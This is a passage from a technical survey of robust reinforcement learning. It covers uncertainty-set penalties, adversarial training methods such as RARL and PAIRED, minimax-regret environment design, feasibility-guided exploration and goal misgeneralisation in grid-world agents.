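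The second quantity is the minimum of uᵀP₀v over non-negative unit vectors u and v, where P₀ is the table of transition probabilities for one state. The minimum occurs when u and v each pick out a single entry, so it equals the smallest transition probability out of that state. The condition therefore stops the adversary from making any probability negative. But if even one transition has probability zero, no positive radius satisfies the condition. Most practical models have many such transitions, including grid worlds, where the learner can only move to neighbouring squares.

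The penalty is still safe in such cases, provided the values stay finite. Allowing invalid dynamics only gives the adversary more options, so the formula gives a lower bound on the return under every valid model in the ball. But the bound can be much too low, as the example shows.

### Linked errors in rewards and dynamics

Derman and colleagues let the adversary change rewards and dynamics separately, each within its own bound, but one cause can change both. A wet road, for example, makes a car slower and more likely to skid. Grand-Clément allows any set of reward and dynamics pairs (r, P), including sets in which the choice of one limits the choice of the other.

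For example, let a single budget ε in each state cover the squared changes to rewards and probabilities together. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives a penalty of

ε ‖π_s‖ √(1 + γ²‖v‖²)

Separate budgets of ε for the reward and the dynamics would give ε‖π_s‖(1 + γ‖v‖), which is up to 41% larger. As before, v − v̄ replaces v if the probabilities must sum to 1.

The general method first replaces the reward r(s, a, s′) with its average over next states, Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) r(s, a, s′). The pairs of averaged rewards and dynamics form what Grand-Clément calls the effective uncertainty set. If this set is convex, compact and s-rectangular, the order of play makes no difference and a single stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. The rewards must now also be rectangular, because the occupancy-measure argument that removed this requirement applies only when the dynamics are fixed.

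Rewards that depend on the next state can break this convexity (see the first section). Suppose an action either leaves the learner in place, with reward 0, or moves it to a second state. In one scenario the learner never moves, and the reward for moving would be 0. In another it always moves and receives a reward of 1. In the scenario halfway between them, it moves half the time and receives ½ when it does, so its expected reward is ¼. A convex effective set would have to include an expected reward of ½ with the same transition probabilities.

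This non-convexity can make even evaluating a fixed policy NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows with a proof that ChatGPT helped to find. The proof needs only one uncertain state and one action. The possible next states are the vertices of a graph. The adversary chooses their probabilities, and the reward for landing on a vertex is minus the total probability of its neighbours. The lowest possible expected reward is −1 + 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest set of vertices that are all connected to one another. For a triangle, ω = 3 and the lowest expected reward is −2/3. Computing the worst case therefore gives ω, and finding ω is a standard NP-hard problem.

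The difficulty doesn't arise if the adversary chooses rewards and dynamics independently of each other and separately for every state-action pair. The uncertainty sets then don't need to be convex, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

### Running times

Derman and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a robust method that solves the adversary's optimisation problem numerically at every update. They tested on a 5×5 maze with rewards of 1 and 10 in two of its squares, a larger grid where a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart.

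| Task | Ordinary | Twice regularised | Robust, with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy in the maze | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy in the maze | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98 to 119 s |
| One Q-learning update on the rover grid | 0.0012 ms | 0.0077 ms | 30 ms |
| One neural-network update in Cartpole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

On the rover grid, all three methods learned the task in a similar number of steps. The solver took more than two minutes, and the other two took less than four seconds.

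With the penalty, robust planning clearly takes little more computation than ordinary planning, but the speedups by factors in the thousands are mostly due to comparison with a slow baseline. For L₁ balls, specialised algorithms already computed robust updates in time proportional to SA log(SA), compared with SA for the penalty. The penalty's main advantage over those algorithms is that it works for any norm.

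The maze test also used tiny radii, 0.001 for rewards and 0.00001 for dynamics. Together they can lower a value of up to 10 by only about 0.015. At larger dynamics radii, the gap between the penalised values and the solver's values grew. Derman and colleagues attribute this partly to accumulated solver errors and partly to their penalty, which does not enforce the requirement that probabilities sum to 1.

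### Robustness in the experiments

On the rover grid, the learners trained with deterministic movement and then faced an increasing chance of random moves. The penalised policy did about as well as the solver's, and both lost less performance than the ordinary policy. Derman and colleagues also tested neural networks on three standard control tasks, Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountaincar, with five seeds and both radii set to 0.0001. They then changed physical parameters such as gravity, mass and length.

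Both robust methods performed better than the ordinary one under changed dynamics, except that all three did equally well when the mass of Cartpole's pole changed. The penalised method did much better than the other two when Mountaincar's gravity changed, but it had already done better there in training. When the dynamics changed abruptly at step 20 in another test, both robust methods again did better than the ordinary one as the changes grew.

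The robust objective doesn't explain these gains. The learning experiments used sa-rectangular sets with the same radius for every state and action, so the objective deducts the same amount, ε_r + γ ε_P‖v‖, from the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, this deduction doesn't change which policy is best. If episodes can end early, it only changes the incentive to prolong or shorten them.

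In Cartpole, each step gives a reward of 1 until the pole falls, and in the other two tasks, each step gives −1 until the learner reaches the goal. The penalty mostly just rescales these returns, so a perfect learner would choose the same policy with or without it. On the rover grid, a per-step penalty favours shorter routes, which are riskier. The improvements probably came from the penalty's effect on imperfect training. A test of the objective itself would need radii that differ between states or actions, or an s-rectangular set, which would make the penalty depend on ‖π_s‖.

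The neural-network version can't add up the values of every state, so it estimates ‖v‖ from batches of stored states and smooths the estimate with a moving average. Derman and colleagues checked the estimate on the rover grid, where they could compute the norm from the full table of values. Settings that made the estimate more stable also made it converge more slowly.

### One budget for all states

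An adversary with a separate budget in each state can make the largest allowed error everywhere at once. Kumar and colleagues give it one budget β for the whole table of transition probabilities:

‖P − P₀‖ₚ ≤ β, with every row of P summing to 1

Only the dynamics are uncertain here. The stated motivation is that most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies near its corners, where all the errors are large at once. In ten dimensions, the largest ball inside a cube fills 0.25% of it.

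A shared budget normally rules out planning one state at a time, but this ball is exactly a union of sa-rectangular sets. Each set corresponds to one way the adversary can divide its budget, giving each state-action pair a radius b(s, a) such that ‖b‖ₚ ≤ β. For the Euclidean norm, the squared radii sum to at most β².

Within each rectangular set, the worst dynamics have the form

P = P₀ − b kᵀ

so the adversary subtracts b(s, a) k(s′) from the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. The list k sums to zero and has norm at most 1. This is a rank-one change, meaning that every row moves in the same direction k and only the size of the move varies. The direction is the same because every row's adversary wants to lower the same thing, the expected value of the next state. It moves probability from high-value states to low-value ones.

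The return involves the inverse of a matrix that contains P, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse after a rank-one change. The worst-case return is therefore

R₀(π) − max over b, k of γ ⟨μ, b⟩⟨k, v₀⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩)

Here R₀(π), μ and v₀ are the policy's return, occupancy measure (in discounted visits) and value function under the nominal model. The term v_b is the value function the policy would have if the radii b were its rewards.

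The adversary gains by concentrating its budget on state-action pairs that the policy visits often, which raises ⟨μ, b⟩, and by steering the learner away from valuable states, which raises ⟨k, v₀⟩. It also gains by steering the learner towards states that lead to more visits to high-radius pairs, which lowers the denominator.

In the two-state example, sharing a budget of 0.0707 raises the worst-case return from 4.55 to 4.68. The adversary moves 0.033 of probability in the good state and 0.038 in the bad state. It moves slightly more in the bad state because its changes make the learner spend more time there.

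When β is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the penalty for the Euclidean norm is approximately

γ β ‖μ‖ ‖v₀ − v̄₀‖

This resembles ε‖μ‖, the penalty of Gadot and colleagues for a shared reward budget, multiplied by the spread of the values. If the policy visits n state-action pairs equally often, the penalty is √n times smaller than with separate budgets of the same size.

### What the shared budget costs to compute

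Evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general convex sets of dynamics. The proof that Kumar and colleagues discuss uses m linear constraints on the dynamics to encode a problem of yes-or-no choices under m constraints. An Lₚ ball has only one constraint, on the size of the error. For p > 1, its boundary is curved, so it lacks the flat faces that the encoding uses. An L₁ ball has flat faces, but it can encode only a single simple constraint, and sorting the costs solves that problem. So the proof doesn't apply to Lₚ balls, though evaluation with them could still be hard in some cases.

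Kumar and colleagues find the penalty by bisection. For a guess λ, they check whether any b and k produce a larger penalty. Multiplying through by the positive denominator gives a simpler problem in which the best k has a closed form. Each check halves the range of possible penalties, so with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, about 14 checks give an accuracy of 0.001.

The hard part of each check is finding the best b. For the Euclidean norm, this means maximising ‖Ax‖ over non-negative unit vectors x, where A is a known matrix. This is NP-hard for general matrices, although it may be easier for the ones that arise here. Kumar and colleagues approximate the answer by taking the eigenvectors of AᵀA, setting their negative entries to zero and keeping the most promising one. The result is always at least 71% of the true maximum.

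On random matrices with 1,000 columns, the approximation took 0.17 seconds and gave a maximum of 51.6, while a standard numerical optimiser took 314 seconds and gave 54.3. Across all sizes tested, the approximation's value was 0.2% to 7% lower than the optimiser's. These errors make the guarantee unsafe, because underestimating the maximum makes the penalty too small and the reported worst-case return too high.

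In tests on random MDPs with equal computing time, the full method found much larger penalties than random sampling of dynamics did. Applying the optimiser directly to b and k did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. Kumar and colleagues assume that β is small enough to keep every probability non-negative. But with 100 states, the average transition probability is 0.01, the same as their default radius, so a random model will usually break this assumption.

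The eigenvector step takes time proportional to S³A³ and needs the full nominal model. With 8 actions, each check takes about 500 million operations for 100 states, which is manageable, but a million times more for 10,000 states.

Finding the best policy is harder still. Kumar and colleagues prove that a gradient method gets within ε of the best worst-case return after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁸, including the bisection steps. The proof assumes that estimates of the worst case become more accurate as training proceeds, which the eigenvector approximation can't guarantee. They also express the robust problem as a max-min over matrices of discounted visits, but plots from 10 million random policies in a three-state MDP suggest that the set of these matrices isn't convex, in which case the minimax theorem doesn't apply. They leave open how to use this formulation to find better policies.

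## Training an adversary, and measuring by regret

The worst case in a norm ball or a KL ball can be found with a formula or, at most, a search over a few numbers. There is no such formula for the worst way to push a walking robot, or for the hardest maze that a learner could still solve, so researchers usually search for these cases by training a second learner that is rewarded when the first one fails.

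### Adversaries that push

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that modelling errors act like extra forces. If a floor has more friction than the simulator assumes, for example, the effect resembles a force on the robot's feet that opposes its motion. Their method, RARL, trains a protagonist to do the task and an adversary to apply forces at chosen points on the robot's body. At each step both networks see the state and act. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Training alternates between two phases:

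1. Freeze the adversary, collect episodes, and update the protagonist for a number of iterations.
2. Freeze the protagonist and update the adversary in the same way.

The maximum force acts as the radius of the uncertainty set. The adversary chooses its force separately in each state, so the set is s-rectangular. If both players can randomise, the order of play makes no difference. Lloyd Shapley proved this for stochastic games in 1953, and others later extended the result to continuous actions.

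Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO, an ordinary policy-gradient method. RARL had the higher average return on all four robots, even with no adversary present at test time. The best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on Walker2d, against 5,093 and 5,418 for the best TRPO policy. The best policies were about equal on Hopper and Swimmer. RARL policies also performed better when the robots' mass or friction differed from the fixed values used in training. But Pinto and colleagues didn't compare RARL with training under random forces, so the results don't show how much the adversary's skill mattered.

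In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) instead let the adversary interfere with the learner's actions. In their probabilistic version, PR-MDP, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step and can choose any action. In the noisy version, NR-MDP, the environment receives the blend (1−α)a + αā of the learner's action a and the adversary's action ā. They compare PR-MDP to a sudden push and NR-MDP to a constant force, such as extra weight.

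PR-MDP is the easier game because the two actions contribute separately to the expected value in each state, (1−α)Q(s, a) + αQ(s, ā), so the learner's best action doesn't depend on the adversary's. This means a deterministic optimal policy exists, and the order of play makes no difference even if neither side randomises. The set of dynamics the adversary can produce is convex and rectangular, and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates it to total variation balls.

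In NR-MDP the learner may need to randomise. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, α is ½, and the reward is the square of the blended action. If the learner commits to any single action a, the adversary plays −a and the reward is zero. If it plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average reward is (1 + ā²)/4, where ā is the adversary's action, so it is at least ¼.

Tessler and colleagues prove that a two-step method for PR-MDP converges. In each round, the learner computes its best policy against the current adversary, and then the adversary moves a fraction η of the way towards its best one-step reply. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds when η = 1 and 693 when η = 0.1.

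Their neural-network version, which they describe as a heuristic, replaces both steps with gradient updates. They tuned it on Hopper and then tested it on other simulated robots, with changed masses and random actions. On most of them, both versions beat ordinary DDPG, even without disturbances. On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG, possibly because the adversary was too strong for a pole-balancing task. Soft actor-critic later matched both versions in the 2021 tests of maximum entropy learning.

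In theory, it shouldn't matter for PR-MDP whether the learner or the adversary gets more updates per round, but in one experiment, giving the adversary more made the results worse. The total number of updates was fixed, so the learner may have had too little training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a similar problem in RARL, where the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist and apply forces too aggressive for stable training. Limiting the adversary to changing the learner's actions bounds its influence, but this approach is better suited to errors in the actions than to lasting errors in the dynamics.

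### Cycles in a two-by-two game

Training can also fail when the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose a robot has to brace to the left or right before a push arrives from one side:

| | Push from left | Push from right |
|---|---|---|
| Brace left | 1 | −1 |
| Brace right | −1 | 1 |

Let x be the learner's probability of bracing left minus its probability of bracing right, and let y be the same difference for the adversary's push. The expected return is xy. The only saddle point is x = y = 0, where both sides choose left or right with equal probability and the learner is guaranteed an average return of 0.

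With alternating gradient steps of size 0.1, the learner replaces x with x + 0.1y, and the adversary then replaces y with y − 0.1x. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0, the point (x, y) circles the saddle point about once every 63 rounds and never gets closer. The learner's probability of bracing left swings between 75% and 25%. If both players update simultaneously, the distance from the saddle point grows by 0.5% a round until x or y reaches the edge of its range.

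Longer training phases don't help, because a fully trained learner always braces on the side the current adversary favours, and a fully trained adversary then always pushes from the other side. Whenever training stops, the learner has a deterministic policy with a worst case of −1. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of a robot in the wind that learns to cancel one adversary's force and so becomes vulnerable to a force from another direction. To address this, the paper proposes training against a population of adversaries.

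Training can also appear to have converged when the policy is still poor. Networks usually produce probabilities through a softmax function, whose gradient is proportional to p(1−p) when there are two actions. At p = 0.999 this factor is 250 times smaller than at p = ½. A learner that has come to "always brace left" may therefore barely change its policy for a long time, even though its worst case is close to −1.

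*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) gives both players an entropy bonus. In this game, the bonus would pull them towards the saddle point, because both should act at random. In a game whose solution favours some actions over others, the bonus would also move the saddle point.

### What averaging guarantees

In the bracing game, the averages of x and y over a full cycle are close to zero, even though the current values never settle. Fictitious play makes use of this by having each player, in each round, choose a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to a saddle point in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

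No-regret learning gives a similar guarantee with a rate. Here regret means the learner's total shortfall from the best single policy in hindsight, against the environments the adversary actually chose. Suppose the adversary picks the worst environment for the learner's current policy in each of T rounds, and the learner's regret is at most δT. The proof has two steps:

- The learner's average return is at least v − δ, where v is the value of the game, because some single policy would have earned at least v against the adversary's average choice.
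- The averaged policy's worst-case return is at least that average return, because the adversary had already picked the worst environment for each policy separately.

The averaged policy is therefore within δ of the best possible guarantee. With standard no-regret methods, total regret grows as √T, so δ falls as 1/√T, and cutting δ to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

The argument holds only if the return is concave in whatever the learner averages. Choosing one of the saved policies at random at the start of each episode, as in Abbeel and Ng's imitation method, meets this condition, but averaging the weights of several networks doesn't. The argument also assumes that the adversary finds a true best response. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), most existing methods train both sides with gradient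 steps. A few such steps may find only a slightly harmful force. In practice, most designers don't average and deploy the last network.

### Impossible environments

Even a perfect search for the worst return can be useless. An adversary that designs mazes to minimise the learner's return can wall off the goal. Every policy then fails, so the learner gets no useful signal from training. Limiting the adversary's strength avoids this, but the designer has to know the right limit in advance.

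Minimax regret changes the adversary's aim. The regret of a policy π in an environment θ is

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of R(π′; θ) − R(π; θ)

and the learner minimises its largest regret. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 as an alternative to Wald's. The robust-regret method for reward models uses it too. If nobody can reach the goal and nothing else affects the return, every policy has zero regret and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that environment.

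The next table gives the returns of two policies in three environments. A policy gets a higher return for reaching the goal quickly and loses 0.1 for a fruitless search. The learner has no way to identify its environment in advance.

| Policy | Open room | Maze | Goal walled off | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

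Maximising the lowest return selects "stay put", because its return in the unsolvable environment is 0.1 higher than that of "search". Minimising the largest regret selects "search". Without the unsolvable environment, both criteria would select "search".

The unsolvable environment still affects training. If the learner can randomise, its minimax-regret strategy is to search in 90% of episodes, which lowers its largest regret to 0.09. The adversary's matching strategy is to wall off the goal 90% of the time and use the open room otherwise. The adversary therefore gains nothing from impossibility itself, but it still gains from environments where trying lowers the learner's return. It also never picks the maze, where the learner's regret is only 0.05, so the learner would get no practice at mazes. Michael Beukman and colleagues showed in 2024 that learning can stall in this way when some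 regret is unavoidable.

For a fixed mix of environments, the best possible return doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so minimising regret is the same as maximising average return. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore works for the learner, and only the adversary's choice of environments changes. If both sides can randomise over finitely many options, the expected regret is linear in each side's probabilities and von Neumann's theorem applies. But there is no simple penalty to compute, because the adversary needs the best possible return in each environment.

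### PAIRED

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate that best return with a third network. Their method, PAIRED, has an adversary that builds environments, a protagonist that the designer wants to train, and an antagonist allied with the adversary. In each round the adversary builds an environment, both agents play several episodes in it, and the estimated regret is

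the antagonist's highest return − the protagonist's average return

The adversary and antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the adversary does too. Faster solutions earn more, so the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

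If all three networks reach an equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist together play a best response, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy. Without that coordination, an equilibrium ensures only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and the gap in return between success and failure is larger than the variation within either. In one example, a safe policy earns 75 in all five environments, while each of five risky policies earns 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth. The risky policies have the higher uniform average, 80 against 75, but minimax regret selects the safe policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each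 risky policy. The example assumes the learner doesn't randomise. Choosing a risky policy at random in each episode earns an average of 80 in every environment, so its largest regret is 20, although it fails a fifth of the time.

In the main experiment, the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a grid. The agent could see only a 5×5 area. The researchers then tested the agent on hand-designed layouts, with 10 trials for each of five random seeds.

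| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary that minimises return | 10% | 0% |
| Random block positions | 0% | 0% |

In tests on a simulated hopping robot, an adversary applied torques to the joints, and the researchers gradually raised the torque limit until it matched the robot's own strength. At that limit, an adversary trained to minimise return reduced the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable, and the resulting policy coped better with changes in mass and friction.

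PAIRED depends on the adversary building some solvable environments early on. When Dennis and colleagues had the adversary fill the grid square by square instead of choosing where to place blocks, the average path the agent solved fell from about 15 steps to about 2. They suspect that the untrained adversary mostly built impossible mazes, which gave no regret signal.

### Better estimates of regret

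Using the antagonist's highest return works in a deterministic maze, but it overstates regret when returns depend on chance. If no policy can win more than half the time, the true regret for two equally good agents is zero. With four episodes each, the estimate still averages 0.44, so the adversary would favour environments with random outcomes.

Later methods estimate regret without an antagonist. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥) samples environments at random, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the learner only on the stored ones. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored environments. One common estimate of regret, MaxMC, compares the learner's return with the highest return achieved so far in that environment. Another, positive value loss, is high when episodes go better than the learner's value function predicted.

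*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) argues that both estimates miss the hardest environments. MaxMC needs at least one successful episode, which is unlikely in those environments, and positive value loss counts outcomes that are better than predicted, while a hard environment mostly produces worse ones. The paper's replacement resembles the negative of the advantage and is averaged over the whole episode. It worked better with both trained environment generators and replay methods, though its derivation assumes a deterministic environment.

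*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses. PAIRED's antagonist fails at first in hard but solvable environments, so the estimated regret there is zero. A method called FARR trains a new policy for every environment it considers, which takes a lot of computation. SFL ranks environments by p(1−p), where p is the learner's success rate, so it ignores any environment the learner always fails.

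### Avoiding failure when feasibility is unknown

So and colleagues study tasks in which the learner only has to stay safe, such as driving a car without crashing. A parameter θ sets the starting state, the dynamics and the definition of safety. For some parameters no policy can avoid failure, and nobody knows in advance which ones. They aim to find the largest set of parameters for which a policy can always stay safe, along with that policy.

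Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), relies on deterministic dynamics, so one safe episode is enough to prove that a parameter is feasible. A failure doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because the policy may just be bad. FGE therefore trains a classifier on two sources: parameters on which some earlier policy stayed safe, which are always labeled feasible, and the current policy's successes and failures. With equal weights and equal sampling, a parameter that an earlier policy solved but the current one always fails gets a score of ½, which is just enough to count as feasible. An infeasible parameter gets 0, so the exact solution never labels one feasible, although a trained network can still make mistakes.

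Each training episode draws its parameter from one of three sources:

- In 88% of episodes, FGE explores parameters that the classifier labels infeasible.
- In 10%, it rehearses parameters from a buffer. Each round adds the solved parameter on which the current policy seems most likely to fail.
- In the remaining 2%, it samples from the original distribution.

The buffer connects the method to saddle-point theory. It holds the adversary's past choices, and the learner improves its average performance against all of them rather than against only the latest one. On the game with return xy, from the bracing example, this rule converged to the saddle point while ordinary gradient steps didn't. For convex–concave games with exact best responses, So and colleagues prove that the averages converge, but they acknowledge that their control tasks satisfy neither condition.

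They compared FGE with eight methods, including PAIRED, ACCEL, random sampling and a version of RARL that picks only the starting parameter. The five main tasks involved a falling agent in a simple map, a car on a two-lane circular track, a hopping robot near a gap, a running robot on a moving platform, and an aircraft that had to stay in formation. FGE had the highest safety rate overall. It covered over 50% more of the parameters that random sampling never solved than the best existing method did. It also did best on two lunar-landing tasks with camera images as input, one of them with nine parameters.

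The version of RARL tested made the second-largest gains on three of the five main tasks, but it also failed on the most parameters that random sampling could solve. On the hopping task, FGE eventually spent a third of its samples on the gap, which none of the other methods targeted as well. Removing exploration greatly reduced FGE's coverage on the driving task, and removing the rehearsal buffer made training unstable.

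The safety rates count a parameter as feasible only if at least one tested method solved it. This is fair for ranking the methods, but FGE's rate of nearly 100% doesn't mean it solved nearly every feasible parameter. Most results also come from only three seeds. Once FGE has solved everything it can, it still uses 88% of episodes to explore parameters that may be impossible. This wastes computation but no longer stops the policy from learning, because the other episodes keep training it on solvable cases.

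### Goal misgeneralisation

A learner can also do well in training by pursuing the wrong goal. If the cheese in a maze is nearly always in the top-left corner, a mouse that goes to the corner earns almost as much reward as one that looks for cheese. When the cheese is moved, the first mouse still navigates competently, but to the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare the two training objectives on this problem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner can average 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may produce it. An adversary that maximises regret would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where this mouse's regret is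 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret solution falls at most ε short of the best return under every mix of the available mazes. The proof assumes the policy can see the whole maze. If it can't, the bound also includes the regret that no policy can avoid.

They tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of mazes that separate the true goal from the proxy. With randomly sampled mazes, the learner pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. In the corner world, PLR⊥ and ACCEL both learned the right goal at 1%. When ACCEL could compute the best possible return exactly, it succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

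The results were less reliable when the best return was estimated. In a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the separating mazes have many keys and few chests, so high returns rarely happen by chance and the estimate is too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling. The adversary must also be able to find the separating mazes. If the training distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them.

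Minimax regret also can't correct a wrong reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is right even in the rare mazes that separate the two goals, but acknowledge that designers may get it wrong in those mazes. If the designer rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, going there would have zero regret wherever the cheese was.
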